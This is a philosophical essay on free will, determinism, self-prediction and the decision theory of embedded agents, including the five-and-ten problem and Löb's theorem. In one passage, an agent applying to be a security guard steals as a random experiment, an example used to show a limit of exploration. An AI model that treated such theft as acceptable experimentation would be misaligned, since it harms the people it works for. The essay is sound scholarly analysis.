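Let P be a description of the complete state of the world in the distant past, L a statement of the laws of nature, and Q a statement of something a person does.

1. Necessarily, if P and L, then Q. (This is determinism.)
2. So, necessarily, if P, then if L then Q.
3. N(if P, then if L then Q), by Alpha.
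4. NP, because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(if L then Q), by Beta from 3 and 4.
6. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NQ, by Beta from 5 and 6.

This argument accepts that the person's decision produced her action, but concludes that she had no choice about the decision either. The lazy argument, by contrast, assumes that she would have acted the same way whatever she decided.

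The two rules can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Suppose nobody tosses a certain coin, although somebody could have. Nobody could have made sure that it landed heads, and nobody could have made sure that it landed tails. The rules then imply that nobody had a choice about the fact that it landed on neither side, but somebody could have changed that by tossing it. Van Inwagen revised the argument after Thomas McKay and David Johnson published a counterexample of this kind. Traditional compatibilists usually dispute step 4 or step 6 instead.

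### Is anyone able to break a law of nature?

In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), David Lewis attacked step 6. He distinguished being able to break a law from being able to do something such that, if one did it, a law would have been broken. Someone who could throw a stone faster than light would have the first ability, which nobody has. Lewis thought compatibilists need only the second.

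Suppose the robot takes A. If it had taken B instead after almost exactly the same past, one charge in its memory might have flipped, against the laws of nature, just before the comparison ended. Everything after that, including the turn into B, would have followed the laws. The turn would not have caused the flip, which came earlier.

Lewis distinguishes two meanings of "no choice about the laws", and the obviously true one may not support the conclusion. But Cyr and Gilley point out that many people think the actual laws limit what they can do now, and consider giving up that belief a major drawback. The corridor robot also has the ability Lewis describes, so free will must involve more than that ability.

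In *How Physics Makes Us Free*, Ismael replies that the argument mistakes a logical relation between states of the whole world for a constraint on the agent. Hoefer explains that Ismael relies on the fact that later states in Newtonian physics also fix earlier ones. Nobody concludes from this that the future forces people to act, so the same relation is no reason to think that the past does.

An incompatibilist can agree that the past doesn't force anyone to do anything, because step 4 is only the claim that nobody has a choice about the past. That seems true even if the past forces nothing. To reject it, one has to accept that people have some kind of influence over the past. Hoefer holds that a different choice would have meant a slightly different past, and he accepts that choices constrain the past without causing it. His view is consistent, but this kind of influence is very different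 from what people ordinarily mean by having a choice about something.

### Several physical states, one state of mind

Yudkowsky's reading of "I could" as "I could if I wanted to" belongs to an old compatibilist tradition. List (2012) objects in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* that this reading makes freedom too easy to have. Someone with an obsession so deep that she could never try to resist it would still count as able to resist, because she would succeed if she tried. List wants "can" to express plain possibility. He argues that determinism allows an agent to be able to do otherwise in this sense, if we ask what is possible for her rather than for her particles.

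He uses "agential state" to mean the state of an agent and her large-scale surroundings as psychology would describe them. An agential state supervenes on the physical state, but several physical states can realise the same agential state. An action is agentially possible at a given time if some physically possible history includes it and matches the actual history's agential states up to that time.

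Suppose Nadia stands at the junction at nine o'clock. A is quicker, but B has a view of the garden. There are four physical states she might be in, with the same surroundings and the same earlier agential states:

| Physical state at 9:00 | State of mind at 9:00 | Physical state at 9:01 | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | Undecided | q1 | Takes A |
| p2 | Undecided | q2 | Takes A |
| p3 | Undecided | q3 | Takes B |
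| p4 | Set on B | q4 | Takes B |

Each physical state has only one successor, so the physics is deterministic, but being undecided can lead to either corridor. If Nadia is actually in p1, she will take A, but on List's definition she can take B, because p3 realises the same state of mind and leads to B. The definition doesn't allow her to take A if she is set on B, or to walk through the wall, since that happens in no row.

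Nothing in her state of mind settles which way she goes, which might seem to make her choice random. List replies in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that having several options is different from choosing among them by chance. He also denies that free choices must be unpredictable. He always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict this, but he thinks he could order something else.

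List's formal definition fits this example badly. It implies that the person can order wine only if at least one physical state that realises his present state of mind would lead him to do so. If his dislike of alcohol would stop him whichever of those physical states his brain was in, he would have no alternative. Yet that kind of insensitivity to physical detail made an intention a good candidate for a cause. List could reply that the alternatives exist earlier, before the person forms an intention, but then some physical detail that is not part of his reasons determines which intention he forms.

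### Is this ignorance under another name?

Cyr and Gilley object that Nadia is in p1, so what would have happened in p3 is irrelevant to what she can do. They compare her to someone playing a video game that seems to allow two continuations. The game's code leads to only one, although different code could have produced the same screen and led to the other. A player who discovered this would conclude that she never had the second option. In their view, List's branching reflects only what the psychological description leaves out.

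List answers that his definition mentions only agential states, so facts about physical states can't contradict it. We treat the patterns that other sciences find in weather or economies as real, and he sees no reason to treat the branching in human behaviour differently. He adds that there might be no lowest level. A world could have endless levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, and it would then make no sense to ask whether it was deterministic overall.

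List is right that the branching does not come from ignorance. A scientist who knew every physical state would still find that some people in Nadia's state of mind take A and others take B. But the scientist would also know that Nadia was in p1, and the question is what Nadia herself could do. For her to take B, her physical state at nine would have had to be different and, if determinism is true, so would her entire physical history. In *No Easy Compatibilism*, Cyr and Gilley therefore conclude that List's view requires giving up either step 4 or step 6, as traditional compatibilists do openly. List ignores the physical past because our best theories of behaviour ignore it. The main dispute is whether those theories are the right guide to what a person can do.

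List has also argued that the consequence argument confuses two levels, because it asks whether agents have a choice about physical facts. Cyr and Gilley reply that such questions make sense, since someone who presses a button at a particle collider may well have a choice about whether the collider contains an electron. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher level phenomenon*, goes further and builds a probabilistic model from assumptions that List's approach is committed to. In this model, physical determinism rules out alternatives for the agent.

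Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, appeals to the location of a person's body. Suppose you wonder on Friday whether to travel from London to Manchester the next day, but stay at home. If determinism is true, your atoms could not have been in Manchester on Saturday. Then your body could not have been there either, and since you can't go anywhere without your body, you could not have gone.

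The step from atoms to body is the disputed one, because it links the two levels. Wright supports it with the example of a machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if the atom passes through, and a green light if it hits the surround. The machine is deterministic, but small differences between firings produce different results. Once a detector has measured an atom's path and shown that the atom will pass through, we no longer say the green light could come on this time.

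The example may rely on a different sense of "could". Before the measurement, "the green light could come on" may mean only that we can't rule it out, and new information can end that kind of possibility. Ability is different, because we don't conclude that a pianist can't play when we learn that she won't play tonight. List can't easily use this reply, though, because he rejects accounts that treat "can" as a general ability. His own example is a pianist who plays a sonata perfectly at home but freezes at an audition, where her general ability doesn't help her.

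### Possible because the agent doesn't know

Meulemans and colleagues offer another reading of agential possibility, one that does depend on the agent's ignorance. Their agent models a universe that includes itself. Several candidate universes may fit everything it has observed and done so far but contain policies that would choose different next actions. All of those actions are then possible for the agent, even if the actual universe has already fixed which one it will take. While it plans, the agent reasons as if its choice of action decided which universe it is in.

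Suppose the corridor robot doesn't know whether it is programmed to choose the quicker route, A, or the one that uses less battery, B. Its past trips fit both possibilities, and it gives them credences of 0.7 and 0.3. Both routes are then possible for it in this sense. In List's sense it can only take A, because it is in fact programmed to choose the quicker route, and every pattern of charge that realises its present state leads to A.

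The two accounts can also disagree the other way round. Suppose Nadia feels certain that she will take A, but her state of mind sometimes leads to B. List would count B as possible for her because some of the physical states with the same agential state lead to B. Meulemans and colleagues would not, because in their account what is possible depends on what the agent believes about itself, and Nadia has no doubt that she will take A.

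Like Yudkowsky's account of "could", theirs helps explain why a deterministic agent compares actions it will never take. It is weaker as a reply to van Inwagen, whose argument is about choice, not knowledge. A woman with an undiscovered phobia of spiders may think she might or might not pick one up, although the phobia will stop her. List rejects readings of this kind because they imply that people who think they have several real options are always mistaken. He also notes that decision theorists distinguish the options a person has from those she considers, which would make little sense if having an option only meant believing one had it.

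### Three conditions, and machines that might meet them

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines free will by three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action it could take.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of its actions.

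List tests whether a machine meets the conditions for free will by asking whether describing it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than a description that leaves out choice. He treats passing this test as evidence of free will, not as what free will consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. On his account, a machine running a deterministic algorithm could still have free will, because he looks for alternative possibilities at the level where the machine is described as an agent.

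For intentional agency, List cites research that found units inside language models which reliably track places and dates, and he suggests that such representations could serve as beliefs. For alternative possibilities, he notes that when people ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction, they seem to assume that it could have stopped. This is weak evidence alone, since people also ask why a bridge collapsed instead of standing. His case depends more on the claim that we explain the car's behaviour by its evaluation of options. A system has causal control if its behaviour varies systematically with its goals and representations, and not only with details of the underlying computation.

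List doesn't say that any present system has free will, but *Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) uses his earlier work to argue that agents built on large language models have "functional free will", as distinct from "physical free will". List dislikes the distinction because it may suggest that the functional kind is inferior. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind that machines could lack. He also attributes free will to the whole AI system, not to the computer that runs it.

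Chess computers and thermostats don't qualify. List argues that a rule taking each position to the next explains a chess computer equally well without mentioning choice. The corridor robot would fail for the same reason, although both machines choose by McCarthy's test. But List concedes in a footnote that if stating the rule requires the program's own method of scoring moves, the explanation may still involve choice. Nobody can write out the rule for full chess position by position, so his reason for excluding chess computers is shaky.

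List would also be more willing to credit a system with free will if it were too complex to explain in any other way. Better tools for studying the system's inner workings might then remove the reason for crediting it with free will. List can reply that the tools would only correct a mistake, because the explanation was never more than evidence of free will. He would then need to say more about what the chess computer lacks.

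### Freedom without alternatives

Some compatibilists accept that a determined agent could not have done otherwise and deny that this matters. Daniel Dennett took this view in *Elbow Room* (1984), although he later defended a kind of alternative possibility. His example was Martin Luther, who allegedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church asked him to renounce his criticisms. Dennett thought Luther acted freely because the action was fully his own. List replies that Luther could have renounced his criticisms, but not without betraying his values.

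Harry Frankfurt had attacked the requirement in 1969 with a different kind of example, which we can adapt to the corridor robot. An engineer installs a device that would force the robot into A if its comparison favoured B. The comparison favours A, so the device does nothing. The robot could not have gone down B, but its own comparison sent it down A, as it would have without the device.

This suggests that deliberation can control an action even when the agent has no alternative. It also creates a problem for List's third condition, because the robot would have gone down A even if it hadn't decided to. The decision still counts as making a difference if we test it with the device held inactive, which shows the link between the comparison and the wheels.

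### From effective deliberation to deserved blame

A person's deliberation may control what she does without making her deserve blame for it. Wright thinks List's argument misses this part of the traditional problem. Theories of choice explain behaviour, but they need not justify anything. An anthropologist can explain a religious ritual without showing that the beliefs behind it are true. Likewise, even if the best explanation of a crime implies that the criminal had options, it may not follow that he had the kind of control that would justify blaming him.

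List told Wright that responsibility belongs to the agential level, so we should look for its conditions there. Wright agrees about the level but answers that ordinary ideas of responsibility may include a further condition that determinism violates, and that List's argument doesn't rule this out. List treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which he says also requires a capacity for moral thought. Great apes, for example, may have free will in his sense without being morally responsible.

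Derk Pereboom goes further and denies that anyone deserves blame in the most basic sense, simply for having knowingly done wrong. He doesn't think deliberation is idle, and he argues that people who believe in determinism can still deliberate rationally and expect their deliberation to affect what they do. In his best-known argument, from *Living Without Free Will* (2001), a man called Plum weighs his reasons selfishly and kills someone for his own advantage. Pereboom describes four versions of the case:

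1. Neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment.
2. They program him at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
3. His family and community train him to reason that way when he is too young to resist.
4. He grows up normally in a deterministic world.

In each version Plum deliberates, and his deliberation leads to the killing. Pereboom thinks Plum clearly doesn't deserve blame in the first version, and that no change from one version to the next is important enough to make him deserve it. He concludes that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the fourth version either. He would still let society restrain dangerous people, and would accept blame that aims to improve future behaviour.

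Compatibilists can answer that the first version differs from the others because other people control Plum as he acts, or that he is to blame in all four. The choice matters for AI systems because developers deliberately shape how a system reasons before anyone uses it, much as the neuroscientists shape Plum's reasoning in the second version. If Pereboom is right, such a system would not deserve blame even if it met all three of List's conditions and could reason about morality.

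## Can an agent predict its own decision while it is making it?

Nadia's friends may be able to predict which corridor she will take before she has decided. Some philosophers think that she can't predict this herself, because no one can predict their own decision while still making it. Isaac Levi summed up this view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". If he is right, deliberating involves not knowing what one will do next, even for a very well-informed agent.

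Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis. The weak version says that an agent who is choosing can't be certain that she will take a particular option, or that she won't. The strong version, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend, says that she can't have any credence about whether she will take it. On the strong version, Nadia can't think that she has a 70 per cent chance of taking A while she is deciding whether to take it. Levi does allow her credences about other people's choices and about her own later choices.

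### Betting on one's own act

Decision theorists often measure credences by bets. If someone is equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a bet that pays $200 if it rains, her credence in rain is 90/200 = 0.45. Spohn argued in 1977 that this method fails for one's own present options. Suppose Nadia prefers B, and its view of the garden is worth $4 more to her than the time she would save in A. Somebody offers her one of two bets that pay out if she takes A, with prices and payouts from Rabinowicz's example:

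| Price | Payout | Price ÷ payout | Net gain if she takes A | Her best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 2/3 | $5 | Buy the bet and take A |
| $4 | $6 | 2/3 | $2 | Refuse the bet and take B |

If her willingness to bet measured her credence that she will take A, buying the first bet would mean that her credence was at least 2/3, and refusing the second would mean that it was less than 2/3. But she cares only whether the gain exceeds $4, because the bet pays her to take A. Spohn concluded that she has no credence at all about whether she will take A.

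Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers an agent who prefers option B to option A and is offered a bet that pays $10 if she takes B. She should be willing to pay up to $10 for the bet, since she can take B and get her money back. By the betting measure, she is then certain that she will take B. The weak thesis then implies that A is no longer an option for her, so the rule "take the better option" has nothing to exclude. Levi avoids this result by denying that agents should have credences about their present options that also serve as betting rates. He accepts that they could have other kinds of credence about those options, but calls these "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

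Rabinowicz objects that both arguments assume Nadia will carry out her plan. If she pays $10 for the bet on B and then absent-mindedly turns into A, she loses $10, so she should offer less unless she is certain she will follow through. Levi replies that an option is something the agent is sure to do if she chooses it, and that she chooses the bet and the corridor together.

Even if Levi is right about that, the arguments may show only that bets are a bad measure of some credences. *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek 2016) gives the example of falling asleep. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would drop. That doesn't mean he had no credence before anyone mentioned the bet.

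Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not give Nadia an incentive. She agrees to either buy or sell the bet at a stated price, as the other party chooses, and has no idea which they will choose. Suppose her credence that she will take A is 0.3, and the bet pays $10 if she does. At a price of $3, buying is worth (0.3 × $10) − $3 = $0 on average, and so is selling. At $4, selling would gain her a dollar on average but buying would lose her one, so she will refuse if she guards against the worst case. She then accepts only the price that matches her credence. Rabinowicz admits that this would seldom work in practice, because people usually have some idea what the other party wants.

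### What would such a credence be for?

Spohn also argues that a credence about one's own choice plays no part in choosing. Suppose the corridor robot's sensor breaks, and the robot has a credence of 0.5 that A is blocked. The expected time for A is (0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 12) = 8.5 minutes, so the robot chooses B, which takes 8. The calculation uses a credence about the corridor but none about what the robot will choose.

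James Joyce accepts this but sees no reason to ban such credences. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell 2019) quotes him as saying that reasoning from "I am likely to do it" to "I should do it" is always fallacious. But decision theory doesn't license the fallacy, because the credence doesn't affect the calculation. If the robot were 90 per cent sure that it would take A, it would still calculate 8.5 for A and 8 for B. Rabinowicz adds that Nadia may have had good evidence about her choice before she began to deliberate, and that beginning to deliberate doesn't undermine this evidence.

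He also thinks that such credences can be useful. An agent can save effort by giving little thought to an option that looks unattractive and that she is unlikely to take anyway. They matter more when the world responds to what she is likely to do. Suppose a prankster guesses which corridor Nadia will take and blocks it, which adds 7 minutes to the trip. She now wants only to arrive early, and she thinks that he guesses A with the same probability, p, that she gives to taking A herself. The expected times are:

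- Corridor A: 5 + 7p
- Corridor B: 8 + 7(1 − p)

If she starts at p = 0.5, A takes 8.5 minutes and B takes 11.5, so she leans towards A. Once p reaches 0.9, A takes 11.3 minutes and B takes 8.7, so she leans back towards B. Both take 10 minutes when p = 5/7. Philosophers call this kind of problem "Death in Damascus". Hájek explains that Brian Skyrms models deliberation in general as repeatedly revising credences about one's options, and that Frank Arntzenius lets deliberation end wherever those credences settle. In these models, deliberation consists mostly of the credences.

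Levi thinks that problems that require such credences, including Newcomb's problem, are not proper decision problems. But Nadia still has to pick a corridor, so it would be odd to deny that she faces a decision. Spohn's point about usefulness therefore holds for ordinary choices, but not for those in which the agent's own leanings are evidence about her circumstances.

### Knowing one's mind by making it up

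The strong thesis also creates strange gaps in what a person believes. Hájek imagines having a credence of 1/2 that he will order red wine tonight. On the strong thesis, he must lose that credence when he starts to deliberate at seven o'clock, although he has learned nothing that counts against it. He must also lose credences about things other than his own choice. If he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and thinks his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can't have a credence about whether she will worry.

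Liu and Price reply in *Heart of DARCness* (2019) that gaps like these are common. An arrivals board shows no time for a flight while its flaps are turning. In another of their examples, Miss Marple is 75 per cent sure that the butler did it until she finds new evidence at lunch. While she walks round the garden thinking it over, it would be misleading to report her credence as 75 per cent, and she doesn't yet have a new one. These examples make the gaps less worrying, but they don't show that deliberation has to produce a gap.

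Liu and Price draw on the philosopher Richard Moran's account of how people know their own minds. Someone who asks herself whether she believes it will rain normally thinks about the weather, not about her past behaviour. Similarly, when she asks what she is going to do, she normally considers what she has reason to do, and answers by deciding. Liu and Price imagine a landlady who asks a guest whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today. While he is deciding, the second question only repeats the first.

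Their restricted thesis is that a deliberating agent can't predict its own act from evidence, the way it would predict a stranger's, but can have a credence that records how far it has got in making up its mind. They think Joyce and Levi disagree less than it seems, because Joyce's credences are of this second kind.

The restricted thesis is more plausible, but it depends on what counts as the agent. The guest might carry a phone that predicts his order from earlier breakfasts. Liu and Price answer that the phone isn't part of him in the relevant sense, because it doesn't share responsibility for what he decides. An engineer could add a program to the corridor robot that reads its trip log and reports a 70 per cent chance of A while the comparison is still running. This program and the one making the comparison could run in one machine without conflict. The restricted thesis rules out treating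 the log program's forecast as a way of making the decision.

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova (2016) holds that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. She borrows two cases from Berislav Marušić. In one, a woman considering training for a marathon knows she has kept 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. In the other, she would certainly train, but she can run only if she wins a place in a lottery, which she has a 30 per cent chance of winning. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. For the woman, the cases differ because whether she gives up training is up to her, unlike the result of the lottery. If she treated her resolutions as a lottery, she might ensure her own failure.

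Vavova also thinks ignoring the odds would be a mistake. A smoker who knows that most attempts to quit fail can arrange support in advance. Vavova doesn't settle how confident the runner should be. She suggests, among other things, that the runner could be more confident than her record implies, because success is up to her. But success was also up to the runner each time she gave up before, and her record already reflects that. A better reason for confidence would be something new, such as a training partner.

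### What a deliberator has to believe

The runner can't sensibly deliberate about training unless she thinks her decision will affect whether she trains. According to *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, philosophers on all sides of the free will debate accept that rational deliberation presupposes a belief in freedom, but they disagree about what that belief is. Richard Taylor and Carl Ginet thought it was a belief in the kind of freedom that determinism rules out. If so, determinists contradict themselves whenever they deliberate. Daniel Dennett and Tomis Kapitan thought a deliberator only needs to regard her options as open as far as she knows.

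Derk Pereboom develops the second view in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, which Caruso (2014) credits with a new account of rational deliberation. In rough outline, Pereboom sets two conditions:

- **Openness:** The agent is not certain that she will do the act or that she won't, and she doesn't see it as inconsistent with anything she takes to be settled.
- **Efficacy:** She believes that if her deliberation favours an act, she will normally do it as a result, and she believes this of each option.

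Peter van Inwagen's example of a room with two doors shows why openness isn't enough. Someone in the room knows that one door is locked but not which. She isn't certain which way she will leave, yet she can't sensibly deliberate about which door to leave by, only about which to try first. The locked door would stay locked even if she decided to leave by it, so she can't believe the efficacy condition of both doors. At the junction, Nadia can believe it of both corridors, even if she is a determinist who thinks that the past and the laws allow her to take only one and doesn't know which.

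A determinist can therefore hold all the beliefs she needs without contradiction. She believes that the past and the laws fix one decision, that she doesn't yet know which, and that she would take whichever corridor she decided on. All three are true of the corridor robot before it finishes comparing the times.

*Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) objects that Pereboom still hasn't explained what separates cases in which deliberating would be irrational from the deterministic cases in which he accepts that it is rational. Yishai Cohen raises a related worry about an agent who believes that whatever she does will result from deterministic manipulation. *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* defends a "hard-line reply" to Cohen's argument, accepting that such an agent can still deliberate rationally. This is reasonable if the manipulators work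 through her deliberation, since she can then expect to act on the result. If they would override any decision they disliked, she can't count on acting on her decision, as in the locked-door case.

### A device that does the opposite

An agent might lose her openness if somebody who knew enough told her what she was going to do. Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that human behaviour has an essential unpredictability, because people can set out to defy predictions. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, shows that a very simple machine can do this. Her example is a box that receives a prediction of which light it will flash, red or green, and flashes the other. A corridor robot could follow the same rule:

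- Told "A", it takes B.
- Told "B", it takes A.

If f(x) is the route the robot takes after hearing the prediction x, a correct announcement would have to satisfy f(x) = x. The robot takes B after hearing "A" and A after hearing "B", so nobody can announce a correct prediction, even though the robot is completely deterministic. An observer who knows that someone is about to tell the robot "A" can correctly predict B every time, as long as she keeps her prediction from the robot. The announcer fails because her prediction is one of the causes of the route she is predicting. She would have to predict her own prediction first, and each time she corrected it, the robot's route would change.

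This looks puzzling because people often illustrate determinism with Laplace's imaginary intelligence, which could calculate the whole future from the present state of the universe. Such a being should be able to tell the robot which way it will go. Ismael replies that determinism doesn't imply that such a being could exist inside the universe. In Newtonian physics, only a complete list of past events guarantees what happens next, because something left out could interfere. In relativity, influences travel no faster than light, which takes about eight minutes to reach us from the Sun. A flare that starts there now could disturb the robot in ten minutes, although no information about it has reached Earth yet. In a later talk, *Laplace Meets Gödel* (2024), she argued that no physical theory would allow such a being within the world.

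Ismael also considers the reverse case, in which a robot goes wherever the announcer says it will. Either announcement would then be correct, so the announcer can pick the one whose effects she prefers. Ismael thinks a decision is likewise a self-fulfilling prediction, which the agent can choose by her preferences because evidence doesn't dictate the answer. The physicist Seth Lloyd instead argues that people can't foresee their decisions because simulating a decision generally takes at least as much computation as making it. Ismael answers that a faster simulation wouldn't help, because the agent could learn its result and then do the opposite.

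Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that the paradox has no implications for determinism and shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction. He is right that the robot can defy a prediction without breaking deterministic laws, since its wiring and what it hears determine its route. Ismael agrees that this defiance is compatible with determinism. She uses separate arguments, about what a perfect predictor could know, to claim that none could exist inside the world.

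She goes further and says that nothing in the causal past fixes a decision until the agent makes it. By the causal past she means only events whose influence could already have reached the agent. She accepts that the state of the whole universe at an earlier time, together with the laws, fixes the decision, which is all that van Inwagen's consequence argument requires.

The ability to defy predictions isn't a sign of deliberation either, since even a box with two lights can do it. An agent's ignorance of its next decision also doesn't show that the decision will have any effect. Neither the deliberating robot nor the one with the display knows its verdict before it compares the times, but only in the deliberating robot does the verdict control the wheels. It would still control them if a silent observer with a perfect copy of the robot knew a minute early that the robot would take A.

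## What happens when an agent reasons about its own program?

Suppose the corridor robot had the perfect copy that the silent observer used. Its prediction would then be part of the deliberation it was trying to predict. Unlike the observer, it would also have to work out what would happen in the corridor it isn't going to take.

The ordinary corridor robot avoids this problem because its designers gave it a simulator, a function from actions to outcomes. Demski and Garrabrant emphasise that an embedded agent starts without such a function. To choose, it needs action counterfactuals, which are statements of what would happen if it took a given action, including one it will not take.

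A common way to get them is to calculate the probability of an outcome given an action:

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action).

If the robot knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take A, then P(take B) = 0, and the formula for B gives 0/0. The robot then has no estimate for B. An agent that reasons by logical proof can reach a definite but wrong estimate, which is worse.

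### The agent that takes the five dollars

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants only money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its universe as two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code and to its own. The universe program pays 5 if the agent's output is 5, and 10 if it is 10. The agent's program is as follows:

1. For a fixed time, search for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
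2. If the search finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, take 5.
3. Otherwise, take 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, even though we would expect the search to find no proof that 5 is better. The agent goes wrong because of the sentence "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0", which we can call P.

In the logic that the agent uses, "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false. So if the agent doesn't take the 10, it is true that if it takes the 10 it gets 0, and equally true that if it takes the 10 it gets a million. This means that a proof of P would make P true:

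1. Suppose there is a proof of P that the search can find.
2. P says that 5 pays more than 10, so the agent takes 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take 10, so the second half of P is true as well.

The agent can work all this out from the two programs, but so far it has proved only that P is true if P is provable. The rest of the argument comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system includes ordinary arithmetic and can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P.

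The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence S, which is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P is true".

1. Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove what S states, and by checking the proof of S it can also prove that S is provable. Together these give a proof of P.
2. We already have "if P is provable, then P is true". So if S is provable, P is true.
3. That is exactly what S states, so we have just proved S.
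4. S is therefore provable, and it follows that P is true. This completes a proof of P.

Given enough time, then, the agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof", although it contains no logical error. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the proof remains valid.

The result depends partly on the order in which the agent searches for proofs. This agent can also prove "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 10", but its program ignores that sentence because x is not greater than y. A fairer program would act on whichever proof about the two payments it found first. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, since the correct sentence is very easy to prove in this simple universe. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. If somebody rewrote the universe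 program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the shortest proof would be spurious.

Löb's theorem also causes trouble outside proof searches. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines standard logics of knowledge and belief, several of which assume that whatever an agent knows is true. If such a logic can express sentences that refer to themselves, like S, then by Löb's theorem this assumption makes every sentence provable, including the false ones. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) puts the theorem to good use, to design programs that cooperate after reading each other's code.

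### A self-model that causes the wrong act

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and it takes the $5 because of a proof it finds while reasoning about itself. If an engineer stopped the search early, the agent would find no proof and would take the $10. The self-model therefore affects what the agent does, although some philosophers suspect that self-models only describe behaviour that has other causes.

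The mistake lies in the action counterfactual. The agent would get $10 by taking the 10, because the payoff is $10 when the engineer forces the agent's output to 10. Her intervention disconnects the output from the program that normally produces it. The agent's own sentence, "if I take 10, I get 0", involves no such intervention and is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent can make the same cut in its own model only if it has already divided the world into an agent and a universe with a hole where the agent goes, "which is most of the work". In their example the division is easy because the universe program refers to the agent by name. A physical world has no such labels, and it may contain copies of the agent or accurate models of it, so it may be unclear what to cut. The corridor robot avoids this problem because its designers made the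 cut for it by building a simulator in which the route is an input.

People rarely have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think that she would take the $5 only if she had gone blind. This thought is strange but harmless, because the $5 still looks worse. The formal agent makes an equally strange prediction about the better option, so it never takes that option.

### Repairs and their costs

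One repair is a rule that the agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and takes that action if it finds one. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains the need for such a rule by describing an agent with the opposite rule, which does whatever it proves it will do. A proof that this agent will take an action makes it take the action, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists for any action we pick.

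The rule of defiance prevents the spurious proof, provided the logic proves only truths. Taking the 10 yields 10, so a proof of "if I take 10, I get 0" can quickly be extended to a proof of "I will not take 10". The agent would defy that second proof by taking the 10, and the logic would have proved something false. The search for proofs to defy must go slightly further than the search for consequences, or the agent could find the first proof and stop before reaching the second.

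An agent that follows this rule gives up some self-knowledge, because it can't be allowed to prove in advance what it will do. The rule is dangerous if the agent's logic contains a mistake. A robot that wrongly "proved" it would never drive down a stairwell would have to drive down it. The rule also blocks only one kind of bad inference and doesn't define the correct counterfactuals for the agent's actions.

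Another fix is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, which researchers call epsilon-exploration. An agent that sometimes takes the $10 will see that it gets $10. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it might treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its other choices. Even after learning to take the $10, an agent that still takes the $5 one time in a hundred because it keeps exploring loses five cents per choice on average.

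An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from exploration. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. If the agent steals as a rare random experiment, the theft may go well, because the interviewer can't predict it or doesn't think a single anomaly is worth punishing. If the agent stole as a regular policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and hire somebody else. The agent therefore can't learn from the experiment how a policy of stealing would turn out.

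A third proposal is that the agent should never be certain of what it will do, because even if it knows its own program perfectly, it can't be sure that its hardware will run the program correctly. This uncertainty avoids dividing by zero, but the resulting estimates may still be unreasonable. Suppose the corridor robot is sure that it will take B unless a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, a one-in-a-million chance, and that a damaged robot would crash. Given that it takes A, it must be damaged, so it expects to crash in A. It therefore always takes B, which keeps its belief about itself true. A little uncertainty about the situation doesn't help either. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong when it reasons about that case.

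The problem can arise even when an agent has limited time to prove what it will do. The agent in the example has such a limit, and it goes wrong if the limit is long enough. Demski and Garrabrant don't predict that future machines will get stuck in this way. They argue that we lack a general account of action counterfactuals even when the agent knows everything about its world and need only pick the larger sum. An agent can also be nearly certain of its action without a proof, as the robot with the cosmic ray is. Many machines never meet the problem, but not always for lack of time. The corridor robot avoids it because it has a ready-made simulator, so a faster processor would not put it at risk.

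### Agents that predict themselves

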